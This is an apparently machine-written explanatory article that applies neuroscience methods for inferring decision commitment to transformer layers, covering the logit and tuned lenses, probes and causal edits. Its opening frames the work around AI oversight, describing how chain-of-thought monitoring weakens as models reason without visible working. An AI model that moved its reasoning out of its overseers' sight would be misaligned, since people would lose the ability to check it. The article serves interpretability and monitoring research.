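# Reading a transformer's decisions from its layers with the methods of dynamical systems neuroscience

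## Population activity in brains and states across layers in transformers

Dynamical systems neuroscience treats the joint activity of many neurons as a single moving point and studies the rules that govern its motion. Researchers have used this approach to study timing, movement and choice, and for some choices they can now estimate, on a single trial, when the animal decided. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, also has an internal state that changes step by step as text passes through its layers. Some researchers have therefore begun to apply the neuroscientists' methods to transformers. Researchers don't yet know whether those methods can show when and how a language model commits to an answer or a plan, or whether they depend on features of brains that transformers lack.

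Developers and governments oversee language models partly by reading the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, but a decision that forms without written working does not appear there. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening, and models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill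 and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

The shift toward unwritten reasoning is recent. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still attributed most capability gains since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out, called chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) has since traced improvements in unwritten reasoning to some architectural changes and to base models that predict text better. Developers want better prediction for its own sake, so the share of reasoning that models don't write out will probably keep growing.

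### The population state and its trajectory

Suppose an experimenter records 100 neurons in a monkey's cortex and counts how often each one fires in every 10-millisecond bin. The 100 counts from one bin form a vector called the population state, which represents the activity of all the recorded neurons at that moment. Each state is a point in a space with 100 axes, and the path through successive points is the trajectory. Neurons in one circuit tend to become more or less active together, so a handful of combined variables usually captures the dominant patterns. Researchers therefore typically work with a compressed version of the state (Shenoy and Kao, 2021, *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*).

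The rule of motion has the general form

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

where x(t) is the state at time step t, u(t) is input from outside the population (from the senses or from other brain areas), and f is whatever the circuit's wiring and cells do to the two of them. Shenoy and Kao start from the linear version, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), in which the matrix A carries the state forward and the matrix B lets the input in. A single variable is enough to show what A does. Let B be 1, start from x = 0 and send in one pulse of size 1. With A = 0.5 the variable runs 1, 0.5, 0.25 and the pulse soon fades. With A = 1 the variable stays at 1 for good, and any later pulse adds to it.

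Real circuits are not linear. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, give a minimal example of what a nonlinear f can do, a one-bit memory whose output has to match the sign of the most recent input pulse. The state rests at one of two attractors, stable points to which it returns after a weak pulse. A strong pulse carries it across the boundary between them, and it settles at the other point. The effect of an input therefore depends on where the state already is. The experimenter knows u exactly in this toy system, but Versteeg and colleagues point out that researchers studying a living brain typically cannot observe the external input to a circuit and have to infer it from its effects on the neurons they record.

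### Weighing evidence for two options

To study choice, neuroscientists often give an animal a stream of unreliable evidence and two possible responses. In one such task, described in the Simons Foundation's *Scientists Pinpoint the Moment of Decision in the Rat Brain*, a rat stands still while clicks come from its left and its right, then turns to one side. It earns a reward if that side had more clicks. A rat that turned after the first click would often be wrong, so it does better to keep track of how many more clicks one side has had than the other.

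The drift-diffusion model puts that strategy into mathematics. It has one variable, D, the total of the evidence so far, which is positive when the evidence favours one option (say, right) and negative when it favours the other. D is a decision variable: a single number that gives the favoured option by its sign and the strength of the preference by its size. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, write the model as

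dD = v dt + σ dW

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence arrives, and σ dW is random noise of strength σ. Evidence accumulates until D reaches an upper bound, a, or a lower bound, −a, and which bound it reaches determines the response.

For example, a simulation might use v = 1 per second, σ = 1 and bounds at +1 and −1, and update D every 0.1 seconds. Each update adds a drift of 0.10 and a random number with a standard deviation of about 0.32 (σ times the square root of 0.1). One run might go as follows.

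| Time (s) | Drift | Noise | D after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| 0.3 | +0.10 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | +0.10 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.60 |
| 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.21 | +0.49 |
| 0.7 | +0.10 | +0.47 | +1.06 |

At 0.7 seconds D passes +1 and the model responds "right". In the continuous version of the model, the probability of a correct response is 1/(1 + e^(−2va/σ²)), here 88%, and the mean decision time is (a/v) tanh(va/σ²), here 0.76 seconds. Moving the bounds out to ±2 raises accuracy to 98% but increases the mean decision time to 1.93 seconds. People and animals show the same speed-accuracy trade-off.

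Bontje and colleagues describe several refinements. A starting point closer to one bound can represent a prior expectation, bounds that close in over time can represent urgency, and a leak makes old evidence decay. In the state equation, the plain model is a one-dimensional linear system with A = 1, and the leak makes A smaller than 1.

Unlike any linear system, the model with a bound responds to each new piece of evidence until D reaches the bound, and then ignores the rest. According to the Simons Foundation, researchers saw a change of this kind in the rats' neurons, which responded strongly to clicks up to a certain point in the trial and then shifted to a different pattern. The researchers named that point the neurally inferred time of commitment (nTc).

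### The residual stream, and depth as time

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Every layer of the transformer then does two things. Its attention step moves information between token positions, and its second step, a small network called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

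h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position on entry to layer l, and f_l stands for everything that layer l computes. f_l also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which causes problems discussed below. The running vector that all layers read and add to is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

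Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, at the last token of each text. Each vector has 4,096 entries, which they call units. Because attention and the MLP each add an update, the recording includes two vectors per layer, 64 in all. This sequence of vectors at one position is a depth-wise trajectory. It has the same format as a neural recording, with layers in place of time bins.

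The resemblance goes a little beyond format. Like the drift-diffusion update, the layer equation adds an increment to the old value. Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate continuous motion on a computer, has the same form, repeatedly adding a small step in the current direction of travel. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise related earlier work in which Lu and colleagues treated tokens as particles that move through space from layer to layer under outside forces and mutual influence, and Geshkovski and colleagues analysed them as an interacting particle system on a sphere.

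In the Llama recordings, activations change gradually enough from one snapshot to the next that their motion can reasonably be called continuous. Over 1,000 text samples, a typical unit's activations at successive snapshots had a correlation above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and higher in later ones. This is partly because each layer adds to the existing vector, and a sum resembles its largest term. But nothing in the architecture forces the additions to be small, so the high correlations are still informative. The speed of the trajectory, which is the length of the difference between successive vectors, rose most steeply in the last third of the model. The vector itself also grows with depth while the angle between successive vectors shrinks, so the higher speed does not mean that the vector changes direction more towards the end.

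### Where depth differs from time

So the format carries over, and so does some of the smoothness. Several other properties do not, and the neuroscientists' inferences rest on them.

A brain circuit keeps roughly the same connections during the second or so that a decision takes, so a single function f describes every step. Each transformer layer has its own learned weights, so its function is written f_l, with a subscript for the layer. This makes a resting point harder to define, because a vector that layer 12 leaves unchanged may still change at layer 13. A single matrix A fitted to all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B is a compromise between 32 different functions and may describe none of them well.

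Transformers also have few steps to analyze. One second of neural recording in 10-millisecond bins has 100 steps, and the circuit keeps running afterwards. The Llama model has 32 layers, after which the output step runs whether or not the state has settled. Claims about where a system ends up in the long run are hard to apply to so few steps. A standard transformer also has no reaction time, because it applies the same number of layers to every token. The drift-diffusion model, other things equal, stops sooner when the evidence is strong, but nothing within a transformer's forward pass (one run from the first layer to the last) corresponds to trading speed for accuracy.

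A transformer's forward pass adds no noise, so apart from rounding, the same prompt gives the same vectors every time. Chance enters only afterwards, when the software draws a token from the probabilities. In a brain, two trials with identical clicks produce different trajectories, and neuroscientists use this difference. If the activity on one of the two trials leans left and the rat then turns left, the stimulus cannot explain the match, because it was the same on both. A researcher who works on a transformer has to vary the prompt or disturb the state to get any variation.

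Because a transformer's computation is deterministic, the prompt and the weights fix the final probabilities before the first layer runs. Asking when the model commits to a decision therefore has to mean asking what the intermediate states contain and what would happen if someone changed them.

A forward pass has no recurrence, meaning that activity never loops back to the units it came from. How much this matters is not obvious. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a study of cortical recordings and five language models, starts from the "unfolding argument", which holds that for any recurrent network there is a feedforward network, one without loops, that maps the same inputs to the same outputs. Correct answers alone are therefore not enough to identify the kind of dynamics that produced them. A feedforward chain can also hold a signal after the input has gone, but only for as many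 steps as the chain has stages, whereas holding it indefinitely requires recurrence.

Attention causes the most awkward difference between brains and transformers, because whether it counts as outside input depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In the state equation, f describes how the population changes by itself and u describes input from outside. If the system is the last token position, information from earlier positions arrives at every attention step. In the usual language model, positions draw only on earlier positions, so the vectors at earlier positions do not depend on the last one and are in that sense outside it. But what attention retrieves from them depends on the last position's own current vector. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* singles out this situation, in which input depends on the system's state, as the one where the two sources of change are hard to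 separate. If the system is instead all positions together, nothing enters after the first layer, and the whole pass counts as internally generated.

### Layers, tokens and loops

"Time" in a language model can mean at least three things, and a finding about one of them says little about the others.

The layer clock ticks once per layer within a forward pass, and all the differences above apply to it.

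The token clock ticks once per generated token. The model adds each token to its own input and runs again, so generation is recurrent across tokens, as *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* notes. In some ways this clock is closer to brain time than the layer clock is. Every tick applies the same weights, random sampling supplies noise, and the process can run for many thousands of steps. New evidence can also arrive partway through, for example when a user adds a message. Unlike steps in brain time, however, these steps pass through text. Later positions can read the stored vectors of earlier ones, but information always moves up the stack, so a chain of computation longer than the stack has to pass through a written token. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines that depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable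 text. For a model that reasons in ordinary words, a whole session has the same opaque serial depth as one forward pass, however much the model writes.

The loop clock exists only in looped models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly before they give an output. Each tick uses the same weights, as in a brain circuit, and passes the state to the next tick as a vector that nobody can read directly. Redwood Research counts the depth of such a model as the depth of the block times the number of loops, so 60 layers run twice are as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model, and 60 layers run ten times are as deep as a 600-layer one. Ordinary transformers have hardly become deeper in recent years, at least among open models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report from the news outlet The Information that GPT-6 Astra is a looped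 transformer. If the report is right, one of the strongest models in use has recurrence within a pass, unlike most models that researchers have studied so far.

### What "commitment" can mean

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* defines decision commitment as the moment when a selection locks in and becomes available to guide action, "whether or not evidence continues to arrive". Researchers looking for that moment in a network often measure something weaker. The run in the table shows how far apart the candidate moments can be.

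An observer who watches D can guess the response better than chance from the first update, when D is +0.40, so the answer is already readable. Two updates later D is negative, and the best guess is the opposite response. From 0.4 seconds onward D stays positive, so the favoured answer has settled. The observer can know this only in hindsight, because a few strongly leftward samples at 0.6 seconds would still have reversed it. Full commitment also requires that further evidence no longer affects the choice, which happens only at 0.7 seconds, when D crosses the bound.

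Each meaning needs a different test. To show that an answer is readable, researchers train a decoder on the states and check its predictions, but the decoder's success doesn't show that the network itself uses the information. To show that an answer has settled, they track the preferred option through all the remaining steps. To show that evidence has lost its effect, they have to supply some and see whether the choice shifts. In the rat task the clicks keep coming, so the researchers could check whether late clicks still swayed the animal. A transformer receives the entire prompt at the first layer, and no new words arrive between layers 15 and 16. To test whether the answer is still open at layer 16, researchers have to alter the state there or alter what attention brings in from other positions.

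## Decoding a decision variable from neurons and from layers

The drift-diffusion simulation's table lists the decision variable D, but in an animal it is hidden, so neuroscientists estimate it by training a classifier to predict the animal's choice from its neural activity. Researchers who study language models do much the same with layers, often using the model's own output step as a ready-made classifier. Both methods give a decision variable with one value per time step or layer. Neuroscientists can also check their estimate against behaviour while a decision is still under way, which is much harder to do in a transformer.

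### From firing rates to log odds

In *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*, Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two macaque monkeys. In each trial the monkey watched a patch of moving dots for 800 milliseconds. Some of the dots moved together towards one of two targets, and the task was harder when a smaller share of them did. After a delay of unpredictable length, a go cue signalled the monkey to report the direction by looking at one of the targets. The electrodes picked up between 100 and 250 units (single neurons or small clusters of them) at once.

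The classifier was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum:

DV(t) = β0(t) + β1(t) r1(t) + … + βn(t) rn(t)

Here r1(t) is the firing rate of unit 1 in a 100-millisecond window at time t, and the weights β are those that best predict the monkey's choices. The decision variable (DV) is in log odds, so the predicted probability of a choice of target 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−DV)). Suppose there are only two units, with weights +0.3 and −0.2 and a constant of −0.5. If they fire 5 and 2 spikes in one window, the DV is 0.6 and the probability is 65%. If they fire 8 and 1 in a later window, the DV is 1.7 and the probability is 85%. Geometrically, a flat boundary divides the space of population states into halves, one for each choice, and the DV measures how far the current state lies from the boundary.

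Kiani and colleagues fitted the weights on 90% of the trials and tested them on the rest. Predictions started near chance, began to improve about 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and reached 86% accuracy just before the go cue. Predictions from single units were, on average, less than 56% accurate.

On a minority of trials, the DV changed sign partway through, which could mean that the monkey had changed its mind or could be noise. Because the delay was unpredictable, a monkey could not tell a short trial from a long one until the earliest possible go cue. Its choices on short trials therefore show what it would have chosen on long trials if the cue had come early. The DV predicted choices with 76% accuracy for the shortest delays and 87% for the longest, so its sign early in a long delay was a fair guide to the choice the monkey would have made at that moment.

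The sign changes also followed the pattern expected from behavioural research on changes of mind. They were rarer when the motion was strong, went from the wrong target to the correct one more often than the reverse, and became less frequent as the delay went on. Kaufman and colleagues, in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* (2015), could check decoded changes of mind more directly, in monkeys choosing freely among reaching movements. On some trials a barrier moved during the delay and left only one target available, so a monkey leaning towards the other target had to switch.

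How often a decoder finds changes of mind depends on which brain area is recorded. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* counted a change of sign in the decoded variable as a change of mind only if the variable stayed on each side of the boundary for at least 50 milliseconds and reached a minimum size. By that rule, changes of mind were common in recordings from the rats' anterior dorsal striatum and rare in those from the frontal orienting fields.

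### Stopping the trial at a chosen moment

Most moments in a recording have no corresponding choice. Short trials supply a choice at a few random moments, but these seldom coincide with rare events such as reversals. A computer that decodes the DV during the trial can end the trial when such an event occurs, so that the choice is recorded then.

In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) built such a closed loop for two monkeys that judged moving dots and answered by reaching. A linear decoder, trained on earlier data from motor and premotor cortex, produced a new DV every 10 milliseconds from the most recent 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity. For the longest stimuli, it predicted the choice on 99% of trials in one monkey and 98% in the other.

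In one experiment, the computer removed the dots as soon as the DV reached a preset value between 0.5 and 5, and the monkey had to answer at once. If the DV is in log odds, the monkey should make the predicted choice in 95% of trials stopped at a value of 3. Over 5,876 trials, the observed frequencies differed from the predictions by less than 2 percentage points on average. The stimulus alone predicted 74.5% of one monkey's choices and 71.5% of the other's. Adding the average DV for that type of trial raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while adding the DV from the trial itself raised it by more than 10. The fluctuations within a single trial, which might be mistaken for noise in an offline recording, therefore reflect what the monkey would choose if it had to answer at that moment.

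In another experiment, the computer waited for a reversal, in which the DV changed sign and held its new sign, and then removed the dots. The 2,712 reversals it detected showed the same three regularities that Kiani and colleagues had found, although the decoder had learned only from the choices at the ends of trials. After a reversal, the DV's predictions of the choices were off by an average of 3.8 points in one monkey and 9.3 points in the other. The larger error suggests that something about the path, beyond the current DV, also influenced the second monkey's choices.

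The last experiment comes closest to testing commitment in the strict sense, where further evidence no longer affects the choice. When the DV reached a preset value, the computer added a 200-millisecond pulse of slight leftward or rightward motion to the dots and then removed them. In an accumulator with no bound, such a pulse has the same effect whatever the current total. In the monkeys, pulses shifted both the DV and the choice less when the DV was already large. They also had less effect later in the trial, even at the same DV. Peixoto and colleagues conclude that decisions end at a bound and that the bound comes closer as time passes. This finding is an average over thousands of trials, so it doesn't give a moment of commitment for each trial, as the nTc does.

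None of this shows that the recorded neurons cause the choice, because the computer changed the dots without directly manipulating the neurons. Peixoto and colleagues call their DV a proxy for the decision state in the brain. They define it broadly, as any signal in the activity that predicts the choice, whether or not it is accumulated evidence.

### The logit lens

A transformer already contains a linear readout. After the last layer it normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two operations to the vector at an earlier layer:

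z(l) = W_U norm(h(l))

Here h(l) is the residual-stream vector at layer l, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and z(l) is a list of scores, called logits, one for each token. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that the predictions decoded from GPT-2 moved more or less steadily towards the final answer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that using the lens amounts to setting the updates of all later layers to zero.

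For a choice between tokens a and b, subtracting one logit from the other gives a margin:

m(l) = z_a(l) − z_b(l) = (w_a − w_b) · norm(h(l))

where w_a and w_b are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. The margin equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is in log odds, like the monkeys' DV, and like the DV it is a weighted sum of activity. But Kiani and colleagues fitted their weights to the monkeys' choices, while the model supplies the weights for the margin, and they are the same at every layer. Because of the normalisation, the margin does not increase merely because the residual stream grows with depth.

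Suppose a model with eight layers has to name the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield, although Chicago is much larger. The logit lens might give these invented values after each layer:

| Layer | Logit, Springfield | Logit, Chicago | Margin | Probability of Springfield, given these two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | −1.2 | 23% |
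| 4 | 3.0 | 4.8 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 5 | 5.2 | 5.9 | −0.7 | 33% |
| 6 | 7.9 | 7.0 | +0.9 | 71% |
| 7 | 10.4 | 7.9 | +2.5 | 92% |
| 8 | 12.1 | 8.3 | +3.8 | 98% |

The margin favours Chicago most strongly after layer 4, changes sign between layers 5 and 6, and then grows. The settling layer for this readout is 6. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, use the same kind of readout to look for a layer where the ranking of multiple-choice answers stabilises.

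A margin can be computed even when neither option ranks near the top of the vocabulary. After layer 1, thousands of other words might score higher than both cities, and then a margin of −0.1 means very little. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examined language models that judge whether news is fake, and found that the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. It is therefore worth checking how highly the options rank in the whole vocabulary before interpreting the sign of the margin.

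### Changes of mind across layers

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used this margin to ask whether models struggle with the questions people find hard. They tested 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two vision models. Only some of the questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois or "fish" for a whale.

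Two numbers summarise each trajectory. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the margin stays in favour of the correct answer, which is layer 6 in the example. "Change of mind" is how far the margin recovers from its lowest point, counting only the part below zero, which is 1.8 in the example. Time to decision differs from the settling layer when the model is wrong. A model that settles on Chicago at layer 3 and stays there gets the maximum time to decision, the last layer.

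Both numbers were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, although the change-of-mind measure did not show this for logical arguments or for sentences that contradicted gender stereotypes. On the questions about capitals, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B tended to favour the tempting city in its intermediate layers and the correct one later. Throughout their layers, GPT-2 favoured the tempting city and Llama 3.1 405B the correct one.

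Hu and colleagues then compared the trajectories with human data, which included response times, the number of times people pressed backspace while typing a capital, and the path of the mouse toward an answer. In many cases, measures taken across layers improved predictions of human accuracy and effort beyond those from the model's final probabilities alone. In many others, they explained almost none of the variation, and larger models did not always match people better. The link between difficulty and depth is also weak within models. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) correlated wrong answers with late settling across several models and datasets. Almost all the correlations (97%) were positive, but 80% were below 0.3.

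These comparisons show that some questions are hard for both people and models, but they do not show that the model would have answered "Chicago" if it had stopped at layer 4. No experiment like the one on the monkeys can settle that. When the dots disappear, the rest of the monkey's brain can still turn its current state into a movement. In a transformer, the layers after layer 4 both continue the computation and prepare its result for output, so cutting them off removes both functions. The logit lens only assumes that the output step can decode the state at layer 4.

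### Learned readouts

For some models that assumption is wrong. Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo 2.7B the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The logit lens was also biased, since its average prediction over many texts differed from GPT-Neo's own average by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

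Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

z(l) = W_U norm(A_l h(l) + b_l)

The matrix A_l and the vector b_l translate the state at layer l into the form that the output step takes as input. Researchers froze the model and trained A_l and b_l to make the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. The trained lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model they tested.

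A trained probe is the closest match to the neuroscientists' method. It is a separate classifier for each layer that predicts a label the researcher chooses, such as the model's eventual answer, the correct answer or some quantity in the prompt. For two options it computes w_l · h(l) + c_l, with weights w_l and a constant c_l fitted to that layer's states. However, a probe can learn to compute something that the model itself never computes.

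Both kinds of training make it harder to tell when a model commits to an answer. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it may find the answer before the model has finished computing it. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more aggressively than the logit lens. In the Illinois example, a tuned lens might learn that states like the one after layer 4 usually lead to "Springfield", and show a positive margin at that layer.

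In the monkeys, the DV predicted choices that the stimulus did not determine. In a transformer with a deterministic forward pass, the prompt fully determines the final probabilities, so any state that preserves enough of the prompt contains, in principle, everything needed to predict them. A sufficiently powerful probe could do that from the first layer. Researchers usually restrict probes to weighted sums for this reason, but even a linear probe may pick up a feature of the question that only correlates with the answer.

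Recent checks suggest that the logit lens more often misses an answer that is present in a state than reports one that is absent. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a different prompt so that the model's output describes what the state encodes. Over 8,864 reasoning steps, the two methods agreed about three quarters of the time on whether the state already favoured the correct answer. In every middle-layer disagreement, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. A late crossing in the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the answer was absent earlier.

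Replacing the logit lens with a tuned one sometimes makes little difference. In the same work the two lenses agreed on at least 99.2% of cases, although the tuned lens was trained on only 30 examples, which may have been too few to change it much. Hu and colleagues got similar results with both, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no significant effect of the swap in an exploratory test on 100 yes-or-no questions. These tests compare a few possible answers, but the choice of lens matters a great deal for predictions over the whole vocabulary. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), common tokens dominated the early layers' top predictions under the tuned lens, while rare tokens dominated under the logit lens.

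### When the code shifts between layers

A margin can change even if the evidence for an answer does not. For example, a state might have two entries, of which the output step reads only the second. An early layer stores three units of evidence for Springfield in the first entry, so the state is (3, 0) and the logit lens gives a margin of 0. The next layer moves the evidence to the second entry, so the state becomes (0, 3) and the margin rises to 3. This makes the lens seem to show a decision forming, although the model has no more evidence than before.

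Neuroscientists look for such shifts with cross-temporal decoding, training a decoder at one moment and testing it at all the others. *Beyond the brain-computer interface*, a review of decoding methods, reports a stable code in the frontal eye field of macaques during an attention task, where a decoder trained at any moment worked at the others. Peixoto and colleagues found both stable and shifting codes within one trial. A decoder trained while the dots were visible still worked around the go cue, and vice versa. Decoders trained when the targets appeared, or during the reach, did poorly at other times.

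The same test works across layers. Belrose and colleagues applied the correction they had trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to the other layers. It usually worked well at nearby layers and less well further away. The loss in performance was larger when the activations at the two layers had different patterns of variation (the correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). So the code mostly changes gradually from layer to layer, but the changes add up over the depth of the model.

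*SemRF* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes the resulting dilemma. A fixed readout such as the logit lens may misread the early layers. A readout fitted separately to each layer can follow the drift, but because the readout itself then changes between layers, a margin of 2 at one layer need not mean the same as a margin of 2 at another. Gu, Aleti and colleagues propose choosing a set of reference tokens, checking that the model's input and output steps treat those tokens consistently, and drawing conclusions only where the check succeeds.

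In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed another correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the tuned lens, it is meant to account for changes in representation between layers. It is not yet clear how reliably it works across models. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that it did not work as hoped on that older model.

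### Readable but unused

Even a perfect decoder shows only that a state contains some information, not whether the model uses it. As *PatchLens* (2026) notes, later layers can overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens. Neuroscientists have the same problem. Kiani and colleagues did not know whether all the neurons they recorded contributed to the decision. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* fitted networks to recordings from a decision task and found that activity that a decoder of the task variables would ignore helps drive the decision.

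Researchers can test directly whether a transformer uses decoded information by editing its state and observing the output. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens and removed them from the model's states. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output, so the tuned lens relies at least partly on features that the model uses.

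Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, got a very different result for counting. They gave six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, a string of identical items and asked how many there were. A linear probe at the final token could read the count at every depth they examined. It was most precise in the early layers, where its rounded output was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, so decoding alone would suggest that the models represented the answer early.

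Dai and Fan then changed the count at the final token by moving the state along the probe's direction. The answer stayed the same at essentially every layer in every model. When they instead replaced the whole state at the final layer with the state from a different prompt, the model produced the first token of that prompt's answer, even if they reset the probe's coordinate to its original value. So at the final token, where the model produces its answer, the coordinate that best predicts the count has almost no influence on what the model writes.

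The count did have an effect at the item positions. When Dai and Fan shifted it at all of them at once, from the middle layers onward, the answer in three of the six models moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for every item they added to the count. Random shifts of the same size had little effect. In those three models, later computation seems to read the count from the item positions in the middle of the network and only then pass the result to the final token. The shift did not change the answer in the other three models, perhaps because they store the count in a form that a linear edit cannot change.

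A broader edit sometimes worked when the details of the code were unknown. Dai and Fan replaced the states of the last eight to twelve items with states from another sequence, left the text unchanged, and let the sequence continue. gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the other sequence's count in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. A probe at the final token alone would have tracked the count accurately without showing that the model was reading it from elsewhere.

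## Inferring the moment of commitment from neural recordings

Peixoto and colleagues used motion pulses to show that evidence loses its effect late in a decision, but their result is an average over thousands of trials. Finding the moment of commitment on a single trial is harder because electrodes record only a small sample of the brain's neurons, and each of those fires irregularly. Researchers usually deal with this by averaging over many trials, but if the animal decides at a different time on each one, averaging blurs the moment of commitment.

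### How abrupt steps average to a ramp

Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second until the animal decides and at 30 afterward. On five trials, the jump comes at 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds.

| Time (ms) | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 300 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
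| 400 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| 500 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 26 |
| 600 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The average firing rate across trials climbs steadily, like that of a neuron that accumulates evidence, even though the rate jumps abruptly on each trial. If the researchers aligned the trials by their jumps, the average would become a clean step from 10 to 30 spikes per second. But they would need to know when each jump happened, and the spikes of one neuron on one trial barely show it. At 30 spikes per second, a 100-millisecond window contains three spikes on average, but about a fifth of such windows contain one or none.

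The spread across trials can also help distinguish jumps from drift-diffusion. In the table, it is widest around 300 to 400 milliseconds, when some trials have jumped and others have not, and it is gone by 600. Drift-diffusion paths start close together and spread out, at least until they begin to reach a bound.

Averaging across prompts can produce the same artefact in a transformer. A logit-lens margin averaged over a thousand prompts may rise smoothly through the layers even if the margin for each prompt jumps at a single layer.

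### The dispute over steps and ramps

In the monkey lateral intraparietal area (LIP), many neurons have average firing rates that ramp up or down while the monkey decides where to look. Neuroscientists widely interpreted these ramps as accumulating evidence. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) asked whether the ramps came from averaging across trials. They fitted two models to the spikes of each of 40 such neurons, recorded while monkeys judged moving dots. In the ramping model, the underlying firing rate drifts and diffuses until it hits an upper bound. In the stepping model, it jumps once, at a random time, from an undecided rate to a high or a low one. Neither model used the monkeys' choices.

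The stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better than the ramping model did. Among neurons with a clear preference, 25 favored stepping and 6 favored ramping. The stepping model also matched the spread across trials better, and the direction of the inferred step predicted the monkey's choice better than the spike count did. Sharp steps appeared when Latimer and colleagues aligned trials by the inferred jump times, but they did not rely on this result because it could not rule out ramping on its own.

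Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains…"* that other experiments contradict the stepping account. When monkeys may respond as soon as they are ready, steps that mark the end of the decision should occur just before the response, but the recorded activity on slow trials climbs throughout. In another task, monkeys saw a series of shapes, each counting as a certain amount of evidence, and LIP neurons changed their firing by graded amounts after each shape. If every neuron stepped only once, later shapes should have had less effect because more neurons would already have stepped, but the effect did not shrink.

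They also considered the model comparison unfair. By their estimate, the monkeys in the original experiment used only about 70 to 300 of the 500 to 1,000 milliseconds of dots. The stepping model could place its jump anywhere in that time, but the ramping model had to start its ramp at a fixed moment. A short ramp with a random start would therefore fit the stepping model better. In *Response to Comment*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues dismissed these points as criticisms of extrapolations they had never made.

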